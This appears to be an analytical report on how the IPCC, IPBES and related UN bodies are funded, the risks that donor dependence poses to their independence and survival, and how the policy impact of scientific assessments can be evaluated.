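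Severe cuts also look unnecessary. If contributions stayed at the 2025 level, these cuts would leave the IPCC's authors without editors, while its cash would start growing again in 2027 and reach CHF 12.5 million in 2029. The significant cuts would keep the full reserve intact if donors gave CHF 0.3 million more a year. Severe cuts would make financial sense only if contributions fell much further, or if governments put saving for the eighth assessment ahead of completing the seventh properly.

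Governments could avoid both packages by giving CHF 5.8 million a year, CHF 2 million more than in 2025. Mike Hulme, a geographer at Cambridge who studies the IPCC, told Inside Climate News that five or six countries could fill a $2 million gap by giving less than $500,000 each. Contributions of CHF 5.8 million a year would be enough to complete the seventh assessment but would use up nearly CHF 10 million of savings. To keep those savings for the next cycle, donors would have to give an average of CHF 8.2 million a year, more than twice what they gave in 2025.

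### The 2027 budget

A budget allows the IPCC secretariat to spend money from the trust fund, but it does not add money to the fund. In late 2026, the IPCC came close to losing its permission to spend while it still had money.

The dispute over the seventh assessment's dates made the 2027 budget hard to agree on, because the secretariat can't say how many meetings to pay for that year until it knows when the reports are due. After the October session in Addis Ababa there were still four possible timetables, with the last main report arriving anywhere between September 2028 and July 2029 (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*).

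At a February 2026 meeting of the IPCC executive committee, two working group co-chairs asked whether they could go on planning an author meeting for early 2027 without an approved budget, according to the minutes (IPCC, 2026). One proposal was to bring the October plenary forward to early September. A month later, Saudi Arabia warned that putting off the decision on dates could leave the budget unapproved, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock*. The warning proved accurate, though Saudi Arabia was also one of the governments that had to agree to the budget.

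Members finally agreed the 2027 budget early on 4 December 2026, less than four weeks before the existing authority to spend expired. Without a new budget, the secretariat projected, the Panel would have had nearly CHF 10 million that it could not use. The new budget is about CHF 10 million, according to Boursorama's *Climat : un budget pour le Giec mais toujours pas d'accord*, an AFP report. That is about CHF 2.5 million below the secretariat's October 2025 forecast. The reduction is consistent with reports that members postponed funding for some meetings needed for the main reports.

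The IPCC announced that it could now continue work on all its planned products. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the working group on physical science, called the announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work would go on "under very difficult conditions". Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) takes these quotes from his interview with the French newspaper Le Figaro. Its journalist had also heard that the decision covers work only up to the Singapore plenary in March and leaves other important steps for later.

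HeadTopics' *IPCC Bilancio 2027 Approvato Parzialmente in Attesa della Sessione di Marzo*, an automated summary of Italian reporting, reports that the budget covers only one of the seven meetings required for the main reports and that the impacts group's meeting is moving from January to April. The summary gives the wrong year for the Singapore plenary, so the figure of one in seven needs confirmation. The delay is plausible because the co-chairs were worried about the same early-2027 meeting in February. If the summary is right about the delay, authors have lost about three months from an already tight schedule, even though money for their meeting was available.

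### IPBES's accounts

IPBES spends $7–8 million a year and has recently received $4–7 million. Stott and colleagues expect its income to stay near the bottom of that range. The platform has about $10 million in reserve, which came from a few large one-off contributions and from money it did not have to spend on meetings during the pandemic. With an income of $4 million, it would draw $3–4 million from the reserve each year, so the reserve would last about three years from late 2025. The reviewers estimate that it will run out around 2028, two years before the current work programme ends.

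The date the reserve runs out depends heavily on income. With an income of $7 million a year, the reserve would last a decade or more. A handful of countries provide most of the money, so a change of government or a recession in one of them could move the date by years.

The secretariat has sought new donors among foundations, companies and development banks, but has gained only modest sums, though some of the partners are well known. One staff member works on private fundraising, and the post was vacant for two years from August 2022. UNEP, which provides the secretariat, is slow to check donors and sign agreements. Donors also get no tax benefit, little publicity and limited say in what their money pays for. The reviewers expect private money to remain far below what governments give.

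The reviewers see three ways to reduce spending if income doesn't recover: scaling back activities, delaying or dropping assessments, or holding fewer and smaller in-person meetings. IPBES members had already moved in this direction in February 2026, when they declined to begin any new assessments.

IPBES's trust fund spent almost as much as the IPCC's in 2025, although Stott and colleagues also remark that IPBES has done a huge amount of work on a budget that is "a fraction" of those of similar programmes such as the IPCC. The IPCC spent CHF 6.9 million that year, or about $8.1 million at the exchange rate La Nación used in December 2026, when CHF 10 million was about $11.7 million. The difference is greater in the years when the IPCC is busiest. The IPCC's projected spending for 2027 is about $11.5 million, and IPBES would spend between 60% and 70% of that if its costs stayed the same.

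The remark is easier to defend if it refers to all the support each body receives. Governments pay for the IPCC's support units almost entirely outside the accounts. If each of the three working groups' units cost as much as the one Japan pays for, the four units together would add about CHF 4 million a year, and most groups have two hosts. IPBES pays about half the cost of its own units from its trust fund, and it has to pay for training and policy support as well as assessments. A dollar in its trust fund therefore has to cover more than a dollar in the IPCC's does.

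## Whether the source of money threatens independence or survival

The IPCC and IPBES could both run out of savings around 2028, and their work may not continue if donors leave and nobody replaces them. Critics of voluntary funding also worry that these bodies lose their independence if donors can shape what a report concludes. A change that reduces one of these risks can increase the other.

Suppose a panel needs $10 million a year, and one government has paid all of it for 20 years and intends to continue. The panel's income is steady, but its staff know that one angry minister could end their jobs. Now suppose that 100 donors give $100,000 each per year. No single donor has much leverage, because losing one would cut the panel's income by only 1%. But if each donor has a 10% chance of dropping out in any year, and the panel finds no new ones, its expected income falls to about $5.9 million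 after five years. Small donors may also be more willing to leave, since each can assume that its departure will do little harm.

### Whether donors influence findings

The argument that voluntary funding compromises an assessment has three premises:

1. Donors prefer some findings to others.
2. Donors can withhold money if they dislike the findings.
3. Authors or staff know this and adjust the text.

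The first premise is true of many governments, as the disputes over approved summaries show. The second is true in the limited sense that any donor can stop a voluntary payment. But withholding money gives a donor influence only if it would pay in return for a different finding, and there is little sign of such bargaining in the largest case. The United States gave the IPCC nothing in 2017 and 2025, the first years of Donald Trump's two terms, and the Panel had no report up for approval in either year. Semafor's *Trump dents budget of Abu Dhabi-based renewable energy agency* (2026) reports that the administration then announced its withdrawal from 66 international organisations together. *Donald Trump's move to quit UN climate treaty risks funding gaps* (Dennehy, 2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio's complaint that the international system was "often dominated by progressive ideology".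 Softening a chapter is unlikely to bring back a government with that objection, so the IPCC would gain little by doing it.

The third premise is the weakest, at least for authors. Their universities and institutes pay their salaries, and the trust fund pays at most for their travel. If a donor withdrew in anger, the cuts would affect everyone whose travel the fund pays for, whatever they had written. Staff are more exposed, because most of their jobs depend on the trust fund or on the governments that host technical support units. A host government that wanted to influence a draft could do so more easily through its unit than through the trust fund.

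There is little direct evidence on whether anyone gives in to such pressure. Stott and colleagues concluded that IPBES had consistently demonstrated its scientific independence. In their survey, 89% of respondents agreed that the platform fulfils its principle on independence and credibility, and 4% disagreed. That principle also covers peer review and transparency, so some respondents may have been endorsing those. People who know IPBES well enough to answer a long survey may also be well disposed to it, and they could easily miss an author's deliberate omission.

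Money does not appear to be the main source of influence over the IPCC's text. Saudi Arabia and India have given the panel almost no cash, yet they are among the most active governments in approval sessions. Their influence comes from membership and the consensus rule, which cost them nothing. The same rule lets a government that pays almost nothing delay the spending of other countries' money, as Saudi Arabia's warning about the 2027 budget showed. Donors may still have some influence through their funding, but making every contribution obligatory would not reduce the greater political pressure that governments can exert through membership and the consensus rule.

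### What donors can influence more easily

Donors have much clearer influence over which activities a body carries out, whom it employs and who attends its meetings. An earmarked contribution is money that a body may spend only on a purpose the donor names. The five governments that paid for the IPCC's support unit in Malaysia earmarked their money to help a developing country host part of the work, which also prevented the IPCC from spending it on translation.

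In-kind support is inherently earmarked, because a body cannot use borrowed staff to pay for travel. A report by an IPCC task group on financial stability, IPCC (2018), records that some governments give most of their support in kind.

Donors who influence which assessments are done can affect what ministers learn, even if every finding is accurate. If donors fund an assessment of invasive species but not one of farm subsidies, a minister who wants to know how subsidies affect wildlife will have no assessment to consult. The plenary can limit this influence by approving its work programme first and inviting earmarked gifts only for items already on it. Donors would then choose among items that members had asked for, though unpopular items could still go unfunded.

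Earmarking can also bring in money that a body would not otherwise receive. IPBES's *Review of the effectiveness of the administrative and scientific functions* (2019) recommended specific projects to raise earmarked funds, because the platform had no reliable long-term income. Some earmarked funding poses very little risk to independence. For example, the IPCC secretariat has sought outside money for its pavilions at climate summits, and sponsoring a pavilion gives a funder no obvious way to alter the content of an assessment.

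A shortage of money can distort a report even when no donor wants it to. If the trust fund shrinks and authors from poor countries miss meetings, those who remain may know less about subjects such as crop failures in the Sahel, which can make the assessment less balanced. This seems a more likely danger than a donor dictating a sentence.

### Obligatory contributions

An assessed contribution is the share of a budget that each member must pay under an agreed scale. Most UN bodies base theirs on the UN scale, which roughly follows national income. In principle, this helps protect both independence and survival, because a member owes the same amount whether or not it likes the findings and cannot lawfully withhold payment.

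The UN climate convention (UNFCCC) is a good test of the idea because it has both an obligatory core budget and a voluntary fund for supplementary projects, although its secretariat supports negotiations and does not write assessments. UNFCCC figures for the end of 2025 and for March 2026 show how much of each budget had arrived.

| Date | Core budget (obligatory) | Supplementary fund (voluntary) |
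|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | €74.1 million for 2024–2025, fully funded | €215.6 million for 2024–2025, 60% funded |
| 31 March 2026 | €40.8 million for 2026, 57.4% funded | €137.6 million for 2026–2027, 46.9% funded |

Obligatory payment looks better on the 2025 figures. The 2026 percentages are harder to compare because the core figure covers one year and the supplementary figure covers two. The voluntary budget is 36% smaller than the previous one, and this change is more informative than the percentages.

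A fixed scale settles each member's share of the core budget, but the convention's members still have to agree on the total, and governments that want a weaker secretariat can argue for a smaller one. For 2026–2027 the secretariat asked for a 24.4% increase and got 10%. According to Daily Maverick's *A small UNFCCC budget fight signals a big climate justice crisis* (2025), an opinion article by an observer of the talks, the approved budget covers 74% of the secretariat's core work instead of 84%, and voluntary donations have to fill the gap.

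Members may also pay late. *Countries agree 10% increase for UN climate budget* (Abnett, 2025) reports that late payments by major contributors, including China and the United States, forced the secretariat to cut costs and cancel events. China owes 20% of the new core budget and the United States owes 22%. Bloomberg Philanthropies, Michael Bloomberg's charity, has pledged to cover the American share, about €18 million over two years.

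Members can also leave the convention, and in January 2026 the United States announced that it would. A former member owes nothing for the years after its withdrawal takes effect. If the remaining members kept the budget the same and divided the American share in proportion to their own, each would pay 28% more.

The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) has trouble collecting even what a departing member still owes. The United States did not pay its $5 million for 2025, and an unnamed source told Semafor they did not expect it to pay for 2026, which left a 22% gap in the operating budget. IRENA says a member must still meet its obligations for the year in which it withdraws. That gives the agency a legal claim but not the money, and it stopped hiring senior staff and began looking for private funding. The usual penalty for arrears is losing a vote, as can happen in the UN General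 Assembly when a country falls two years behind with its dues, but this hardly matters to a government that is leaving the organisation.

In the Lowy Institute's *The IPCC is running out of money*, Mohd Yunus calls for "treaty-like funding arrangements" that would protect the IPCC from political cycles. The convention and IRENA are both based on treaties, yet the change of government in Washington damaged the finances of both. Obligatory payment probably makes members slower to stop paying, but they can still leave.

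### UNSCEAR

UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation, is the clearest example of an assessment body with obligatory funding. The UN pays for its secretariat from the regular budget, to which all members must contribute. The approved amount for 2025 was about $1.2 million. A government that dislikes one of UNSCEAR's findings cannot withhold money from it without falling behind on its UN dues.

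The UN's regular budget is itself short of money. When the UN does not spend its whole budget, it normally credits the remainder against members' future dues. Global Issues' *UN faces ‘race to bankruptcy’ as Guterres unveils sharply reduced 2026 budget* (2025) describes a proposal to suspend these credits when cash runs short. In December 2025 the General Assembly approved $3.45 billion for 2026, about $270 million less than for 2025. It largely followed the Secretary-General's plan to remove almost 19% of posts, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. Some UN bodies did not receive all the money the Assembly had approved. UN-Habitat, the UN's housing and cities programme, received $12.3 million of the $15.0 million due to it for 2025, according to its *Financial report as at 31 December 2025* (2026).

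UNSCEAR received its money but could not fill all its posts. *Audit of United Nations Environment Programme secretariat functions* (2026), by the UN's internal auditors (OIOS), found that UN headquarters had passed on UNSCEAR's regular budget in full and on time, although UNSCEAR's bureau had complained about both the timing and the amounts. Yet four of the secretariat's eight posts, including the secretary's, were vacant in March 2026. UNSCEAR had approved candidates for two of them, but the candidates could not start because the UN Secretariat had frozen hiring in March 2025.

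The secretariat used its voluntary trust fund to pay two key staff members while it waited for the freeze to end. The fund fell from $345,064 at the start of 2024 to $3,651 at the end of March 2026, and both lost their jobs. The lack of staff contributed to the postponement of the committee's annual session planned for May 2026, and the committee could not approve timelines for new evaluations. Four existing evaluations had also run one or two years late. The freeze cannot explain most of that delay, because the evaluations were due in 2022 and 2023. OIOS also lists slow input from the committee and complex data among the causes.

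UNSCEAR's worry was about its independence from UNEP, which has run its secretariat since 1976. In June 2025 the committee told the General Assembly that UNEP seemed to be moving from administrative support towards treating the committee as part of its own programme, which could undermine its autonomy. UNEP has since accepted the auditors' recommendation to define each side's role in a formal document. Obligatory funding protected UNSCEAR from individual donors, but left it subject to the UN's hiring rules and to a dispute with UNEP, which employs its staff.

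### Whether the IPCC could adopt a scale

Some members of the IPCC's task group compared ways to fund the Panel in *Pros and Cons of the Funding Options* (2017), but the group reached no consensus. They listed secure planning and a broader base of contributors as advantages of obligatory payment. The disadvantages they listed were that the Panel would have to change its principles and that a compulsory scale would be unfair to governments that already give a lot in kind. Canada added that the cost might make some countries disengage.

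The United States, then the largest donor, said the Panel had already decided against obligatory payment and asked it to remove the whole comparison. If the comparison stayed, the United States wanted "planning security" deleted from the list of advantages.

The IPCC needs CHF 5.8 million a year to finish its current cycle with its minimum reserve intact. By a rough calculation, if members contributed on the climate convention's scale, the United States would owe about CHF 1.3 million of that, close to what it gave voluntarily in 2023 and 2024. China would owe nearly CHF 1.2 million a year, about four times its total cash contributions since 1989. At the UN scale's minimum rate of 0.001%, the smallest economies would each owe CHF 58 a year. Canada's concern about cost therefore has little force for the poorest members, but large emerging economies would face a substantial new bill and could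 block the change. Even with such a scale, the Panel would have lost more than a fifth of its income when the United States left.

An easier version would use the UN scale as a guide for voluntary contributions, as governments suggested to the task group in 2018. The principles would not need to change, and every finance ministry could see its fair share. One government told the group that others' failure to pay made it less willing to give more. Some feared that larger gifts from existing donors would discourage new ones. A published guide might help with both problems, but only 12 of the 195 members answered the group's letter, and many of those were already regular donors.

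### Multi-year pledges

Australia told the task group that a country unable to increase its contribution might still promise to continue it for several years. This would help the secretariat plan and could protect independence. A government that commits money for a whole assessment cycle before authors start writing has less to threaten them with when the draft appears.

The obstacles are mostly administrative. Many governments set their budgets one year at a time, and some have rules against longer pledges. Others pledged support for the IPCC's entire sixth assessment, though a new government can break such a pledge. Some would-be donors' finance ministries could not easily release money without an invoice. The task group's co-chairs suggested that these donors tell the secretariat how much they wished to give, so that it could send one.

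### Private money and its safeguards

Private donors could replace some lost government money, but they may have a stake in the findings. A foundation may campaign for a policy that a report assesses, and a company may sell a product that the report examines. The comparison prepared for the IPCC treated company money as the more difficult case because accepting it would require significant changes to the Panel's principles. It listed the low risk of conflicts of interest as an advantage of money from foundations and research institutions, and the existence of that risk as a drawback. New Zealand pointed out that both could be true. France thought crowdfunding would carry little risk of such conflicts because each gift would be small.

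Canada proposed a donor policy that would bar outside funders from influencing decisions about the IPCC's operations or work programme. Such a rule would stop a pesticide manufacturer from choosing who writes a chapter on pesticides. Staff might still worry about the manufacturer's next gift, so a body would also need to limit how much it received from any one company. Pooling gifts in a general fund also helps, because no donor can then claim to have paid for a particular chapter. The simplest precaution is to refuse money from companies whose products are under assessment, although for the new chemicals panel that would exclude much of the industry most interested in giving.

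Some of the obstacles IPBES met in raising private money are also partial safeguards. UNEP's checks on donors are slow, but they can keep out unsuitable ones. Limits on earmarking leave the plenary in charge of the work programme, and limits on publicity make it hard for a company to use its gift to improve its reputation. IPBES could speed up the checks without making them less strict, but relaxing the limits on earmarking or publicity would give donors more in return for their money.

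IPBES's fundraising post was empty for two years, which protected neither its independence nor its survival. Its modest fundraising results are therefore only weak evidence of how much private donors would give to a properly staffed effort. The 2019 review had already found the fundraising strategy unconvincing, and Stott and colleagues still recommended adding measurable targets with dates.

Bloomberg Philanthropies' pledge to the climate convention shows that a foundation can offer a large sum quickly. It would also make the convention dependent on one private donor for more than a fifth of its core budget, and no treaty obliges that donor to keep paying. The risk to independence is fairly small because governments write the convention's decisions. The risk would be greater if one foundation paid a fifth of the cost of an assessment.

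### Reserves and endowments

A reserve gives a body time to react when a donor leaves, but this protection ends when the reserve runs out. The IPCC's savings allowed it to keep working in 2025 without American money. They also weakened any pressure to change its reports in order to regain that money, because the IPCC could still pay its immediate bills.

An endowment is a fund large enough for a body to operate on the investment income without spending the capital. It would protect both continuity and independence, since donors could not take their gifts back, but raising enough money would be difficult. The IPCC's planned work costs an average of CHF 8.2 million a year until 2029. To cover that at a return of 4% after inflation, the IPCC would need an endowment of about CHF 205 million, more than all the contributions it recorded between 1989 and June 2025.

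## What policy impact means

A government deciding whether to give the IPCC or IPBES more money will want to know what their reports change. The answer depends on what counts as a change, since an assessment's effects could include both a minister quoting its summary in a speech and a lake recovering from acid rain.

### From output to impact

Evaluators often describe these effects as a sequence of output, use, outcome and impact. An output is something a body produces, such as a report. Use means that someone draws on the output in their own work. An outcome is what users then do differently, and an impact is what changes in the world as a result.

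Cash and Clark (2001), in *From Science to Policy*, describe assessments at both ends of the ladder. European assessments of acid rain, which supported government action under a 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution, reached the top. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, which UNEP launched in November 1995, never got past the bottom rung.

| Rung | European acid rain assessments | Global Biodiversity Assessment |
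|---|---|---|
| Output | Studies of air pollution and the damage it does | A report of over 1,000 pages, with more than 1,500 scientists taking part |
| Use | Governments drew on them under the convention | Parties to the biodiversity treaty largely ignored it |
| Outcome | Governments acted to reduce the pollution | It did not help to shape the political agenda, and countries did not use it for their own conservation work |
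| Impact | Less damage to lakes and forests | None reported |

Reviewers generally praised the biodiversity report, but one scientist who took part said that it "sank like a lead balloon". Its sponsors had kept it separate from the treaty to protect the science from politics, but some of the treaty's parties refused to accept any outside assessment.

The further an effect is from an assessment's outputs, the harder it is to credit to the assessment, because more causes are at work. Damage from acid rain, for example, fell partly because heavy industry in Central and Eastern Europe shrank after 1989. Funders therefore have the best evidence for outputs, which they care about least.

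The ladder also misses effects that do not come from a finished report. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006) began by studying reports, but concluded in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* that they should have been studying the process that produces them. Scientists and officials argue with and learn from each other for years before publication, and an official may change a policy before there is a report to cite. The 2019 review of IPBES found effects of this sort, such as new activity among academic groups and regional conservation coalitions.

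### Kinds of use

Instrumental use changes a decision. Some farmers in Zimbabwe, for example, used rainfall forecasts based on global assessments of El Niño when deciding what to plant. Companies also changed their approach to regulation of ozone-depleting chemicals after the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of atmospheric scientists, reported in 1988.

Conceptual use changes how people understand a problem. This includes policymakers' ideas about what the problem is, what causes it and what might solve it, according to the University of Oslo's summary of a 2020 discussion paper by Jakob Edler, Maria Karaulova and Katharine Barker. A 1985 assessment at Villach in Austria helped to move the greenhouse effect from the scientific agenda to the political one, although it did not settle any particular policy. Pearce and Mahony (2023) credit the IPCC with helping to keep climate change on the political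 agenda.

Symbolic use means citing an assessment to defend a decision already made. If a government decides to close a coal-fired power station because it loses money, and then cites an IPCC report in the announcement, the report did not affect the decision. A useful test is whether the government would have chosen differently if the report had reached the opposite conclusion. Symbolic use can still have consequences, because a minister who cites the IPCC to defend a popular closure will find it more awkward to dismiss the IPCC the next year.

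Conceptual use is probably the most important kind in the long term, but evaluators can easily overlook it. In Maine and Hawai'i, projections of sea-level rise had little direct effect on coastal policy but contributed to gradual changes in how both states dealt with the issue, so an evaluator who looked only for new regulations would have concluded that the projections had failed.

### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

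The best-known explanation of why some assessments have influence comes from Cash, Clark and colleagues in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). They argue that efforts to link science to action are more likely to succeed if users find the information credible, relevant and legitimate, all at the same time. (They call relevance "salience".)

Information is credible to people who think it meets scientific standards. Most users cannot check this themselves, so they judge it by who took part, how the work was done and whether the organisation has been right before. Information is relevant if it bears on a choice the user faces, is at the right scale and arrives in time. It is legitimate if the user thinks the process was fair and took account of people like them.

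An earlier working paper by Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, builds its argument from a simple case in which one scientist advises one official. The official will ignore the advice if it answers a question that nobody in the ministry is asking. If a second scientist disagrees with the first, the official has to decide which of them to believe. If several officials with different interests are involved, each will also want to know whether the scientists listened to the others and not to them.

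On this account, strength in two of the qualities cannot make up for a serious weakness in the third. The Global Biodiversity Assessment had good scientists, but much of it covered questions that did not matter to the treaty's parties, and some developing countries were hostile to it. The early IPCC had strong procedures for ensuring credibility, but participants from developing countries objected that it included too few of their scientists and too little of their perspective.

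Clark and colleagues found that some minimum level of all three appeared to be necessary for influence but not sufficient, so an assessment that users trust, need and consider fair can still have little influence.

### The evidence and the trade-offs

The working paper draws on a review of earlier research, workshops with practitioners and four sets of case studies: water management on the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, international agricultural research and North Atlantic fisheries. None of the four is much like a global panel with a plenary of governments.

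The water study gives the clearest comparison. In south-west Nebraska, farmers and local managers told scientists what they wanted a model of the local aquifer to show, such as how fast it would shrink if the district capped pumping. Federal scientists supplied the modelling and peer review, and local technicians measured the wells. A district manager and an agricultural adviser, who answered to both sides, coordinated the work. Managers in several Texas districts also saw a need to regulate pumping by the late 1990s, but they had no close links to researchers and lacked information that would convince local people regulation was worthwhile.

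This is reasonable evidence that links between scientists and users help. But Texas landowners also have stronger legal rights to the water under their land than Nebraskans do, so managers in Texas might have struggled even with an excellent model.

The 2006 book that Clark and colleagues introduce has nine further case studies, several on global assessments. Its editors chose the cases for variety and say they aimed to explore propositions, not test hypotheses. They identified the three qualities in an initial round of cases, then had the researchers go back and look for them more systematically. That is a sensible way to develop an idea, but it makes the later findings a less independent test of it.

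The three qualities can also work against each other. If officials help to choose the questions, the answers are more likely to be relevant, but outsiders may suspect political interference. Excluding officials reduces that suspicion but makes the answers less likely to be relevant, as the biodiversity report's sponsors discovered. Widening an assessment from the causes of a problem to its costs and remedies adds subjects that decision-makers value, but also brings more disputed methods and more arguments about whose interests count. At one stage, the IPCC admitted only experts with a record of peer-reviewed publications. This protected its credibility but excluded some of the people who knew most about local impacts, because their knowledge came from practice.

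Bringing scientists from developing countries into an assessment dominated by scientists from rich countries can fill gaps in the evidence, suggest more useful questions and make the process fairer, all at the same time. Timing can also reduce the conflict between these aims. The organisers of a US national climate assessment started with regional groups of interested people, who helped to set the agenda, and left the more selective expert analysis until later. Cash and colleagues admit that they have no formula for the right balance.

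### Objections

Calling an assessment "credible" is incomplete without saying to whom. According to one study in the 2006 book, global assessments of climate and biodiversity had much less influence in India than in developed countries. *Contesting and Integrating Multiple Ways of Knowing in Collaborative Natural Resource Governance* describes agricultural producers who challenged scientific claims that conflicted with their own experience of the land. Clark and colleagues accept this and treat the three qualities as judgements that each audience makes. But this makes the theory less useful as advice, because a panel with more than 100 member governments can't become "more legitimate" to all of them if they disagree about what a fair process is.

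A more damaging problem is that researchers often judge the three qualities after they know what happened. *Institutional partnerships enable long-term use of Earth observations in water security*, for example, says a programme of regional centres succeeded because respected host institutions made it legitimate, leading scientists made it credible, and users' involvement in the design made it relevant. That may be true, but if the centres had failed, an evaluator could have looked at the same arrangements and concluded that users had not been involved enough. This problem especially affects judgements of relevance, because the most obvious sign that officials found a report relevant is that they used it.

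A better test would have users rate an assessment before anyone knew its effects. The theory says only that trust, relevance and fairness are necessary for influence, so a trusted, relevant and fair assessment that changed nothing would not refute it. An influential assessment that clearly lacked one of these qualities would be evidence against it. The early IPCC may be an example, because governments agreed a climate convention in 1992 despite developing countries' complaints about the process. A defender could reply that the process was still fair enough, which is hard to disprove because Cash and colleagues say only that minimum levels exist and vary between issues.

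Other critics think interests matter more than any quality of the assessment. Many scholars of international relations expect governments to distrust information from abroad, particularly when their security or economy is at stake. Some case studies support a version of this view. The Villach assessment succeeded where earlier climate assessments had failed largely because the political context had changed. Acid rain assessments likewise gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe because politics there changed, not because the assessments improved.

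The political scientist Peter Haas gives a reason to doubt that interests determine everything. *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics* summarises his idea of an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about a problem and a common policy project. When governments are uncertain about a problem, these experts help them work out what their interests are. For example, a fishing country that does not know why its catch is falling has no settled interest in any particular remedy.

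Interests and process can both matter, even within one region. Polish and Bulgarian officials and others responded differently to assessments commissioned by the European Union and the World Bank, and the study of that case attributes the difference to how the assessments were carried out. The three qualities probably have the most effect on governments that are undecided or lack information, and little effect on a government that understands the evidence and expects to lose from acting on it.

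Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and politics, questions whether credibility can be separated from politics. In a passage that Cash and colleagues quote, she argues that scientists have to draw their own line between science and policy to support their claims to authority. Miller and Erickson, in *The Politics of Bridging Scales and Epistemologies*, apply similar thinking to global assessments, which they see as helping to build a particular kind of international order. An assessment that presents science in a single framework can shut some people out of global decisions. Even if its findings are correct, a panel may therefore gain influence with governments while making it harder for others to be heard.

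Maas, Montana and colleagues (2021), in *Effectively empowering*, complain that the three qualities have often become procedural "checkboxes". They would ask whom an assessment helps to act, counting campaigners, city governments and Indigenous communities as well as diplomats. This question is a useful addition to the three qualities but cannot replace them, because a city government also needs to know whether the findings are reliable.

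### Attribution and contribution

Attribution means showing that a change would not have happened, or not in the same way, without the assessment. Clark and colleagues first defined influence in these terms, as getting governments and others to adopt different policies and behaviour than they otherwise would have. Attribution requires a comparison with what would have happened without the report, which nobody can observe.

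Contribution is the weaker claim that the assessment was one of several causes that together produced the change. To support it, an evaluator sets out how the assessment was supposed to have its effect, looks for evidence of each step and checks whether something else explains the change better.

The difference matters when there is more than one sufficient cause. Suppose a report and a court ruling would each have been enough to make a government ban a chemical. If either had not existed, the other would still have produced the ban. A strict test of attribution therefore gives neither any credit, even if officials relied on both.

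Suppose two countries ban the same four pesticides a year after an international assessment of pollinators. Country A cites the assessment at the start of its law, while Country B never mentions it. The citation suggests that the assessment mattered in Country A, but drafts of the law could support or contradict this. If they show that ministers had chosen all four pesticides before the assessment was finished, and that a lawyer added the citation in the final week, the use was symbolic. If earlier drafts listed only three pesticides, and officials added the fourth after reading the chapter on it, the assessment probably changed the law.

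Country B's silence about the assessment is equally weak evidence that the assessment had no effect there. An internal memo might repeat its ranking of the pesticides without naming the source, or the official who wrote the law might have spent two years reviewing drafts of the assessment. Country B might also have copied Country A's law, in which case the assessment could have affected Country B only through its effect on Country A. Or both countries might export fruit to a large market that had just banned residues of all four pesticides. An evaluator would then want to know whether similar exporters passed the same law without considering the assessment.

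Influence is also harder to prove if the assessment reviews existing research, as those of the IPCC and IPBES do, because most of its facts are already available elsewhere. Country B's officials could have found the harm to bees in the original studies, so proof that they relied on the science is not proof that they relied on the assessment. The evaluator needs to find something that the assessment added, such as its ranking of the pesticides, its judgement of how certain the evidence was, or the approval of the finding by Country B's own delegates. That approval might have persuaded a reluctant agriculture minister.

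Interviews, drafts and dated memos can provide good evidence that an assessment contributed to policy in a single country, but they are less helpful for tracing influence that spreads slowly. A long study of Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, described by Maas and colleagues, found that some recommendations were adopted quickly, while others had a diffuse, "atmospheric" influence that could not be separated from other influences. The 2019 IPBES reviewers thought it too early to judge that platform's impact, partly because of such delays. A later evaluation can capture more of an assessment's effects, but those effects are harder to attribute to it because other causes have also had more time to act.

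### Whether policy change is a fair test

The IPCC and IPBES are not allowed to tell governments what to do, so it can seem unfair to rate them poorly when governments do nothing. If a minister reads a report on pollinators, understands it and keeps a pesticide because a ban would cost farmers too much, the report has still served its purpose. Sometimes the evidence supports the existing policy, and the right response is to keep it. A panel whose funding depended on policy change would also have a reason to exaggerate the case for action, which would damage the credibility that makes its findings useful.

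The argument on the other side is that governments pay for assessments to make better decisions. Maas and colleagues point out that assessments ultimately aim to improve conditions for people and nature, even though the experts who write them claim to be neutral about which result is best. The IPBES reviewers wanted the platform to be more deliberate about its eventual effect on biodiversity, and to give decision-makers a range of policy options with the risks of each. They also warned against using "policy relevance" to avoid that task. If a body published for 30 years without changing a single decision, never having recommended anything would be a weak defence.

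A single government's refusal to act is poor evidence against an assessment, because the government may have good reasons, or selfish ones that no report could overcome. But when many countries make many decisions, a useful assessment should change some of them. If it changes none, the most likely explanation is that it contained nothing officials needed to know, or that they never took it in.

The fairest standard is whether decision-makers understood the relevant findings in time and took them into account, whatever they then chose. By this standard, a panel succeeds if a minister weighs its evidence and still keeps a pesticide, but not if the minister bans the pesticide without having heard of the evidence. The panel can reasonably answer for the accuracy, timing and clarity of its work, and for whether it asked users what they needed, while governments have to answer for the decision.

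## How policy impact is measured

Assessment bodies and researchers measure policy impact through things they can easily observe, from downloads of a fact sheet to the wording of a treaty. They do this because nobody routinely records whether ministers understood a finding before they made a decision. IPBES has relied heavily on examples of impact that other people send in.

### TRACK, the IPBES impact database

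TRACK is a public database where governments' official contacts and other interested people can report uses of IPBES's work. It held 617 events on 27 October 2025, according to Stott and colleagues.

The TRACK total is weak evidence of impact. IPBES's *Impact Tracking Page* describes TRACK as an indicative list, kept mainly for communications, outreach and public relations. The secretariat screens entries for basic eligibility but does not independently verify them. Most entries come from third parties, media reports and similar sources.

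The entries vary greatly in importance. Thirty consecutive entries, dated from late April to late September 2022, include a €50 million initiative on preventing pandemics, training on IPBES and IPCC reports for new French MPs, and a light show at Dublin Zoo about the million species at risk of extinction. IPBES labelled only three of the 30 as changes in law, regulation or policy: Newcastle City Council's declaration of a "biodiversity emergency", a set of proposals from an electricity industry association, and a report by parties to the Antarctic Treaty. Four others describe work by UNESCO, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) or a network that UNDP leads. Both agencies are partners of IPBES, so a funder can learn little from their use of its reports about how widely the reports are used.

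Stott and colleagues give more substantial examples. Japan's cabinet approval process for the national biodiversity plan cites IPBES assessments, and the European Union has updated its list of invasive species because of them. If the second claim is right, it is a clear case of instrumental use, since EU law restricts the keeping and sale of listed species. An evaluator could test the claim by checking which species the EU added, when officials began work on each, and whether the case for listing depended on anything in the IPBES report.

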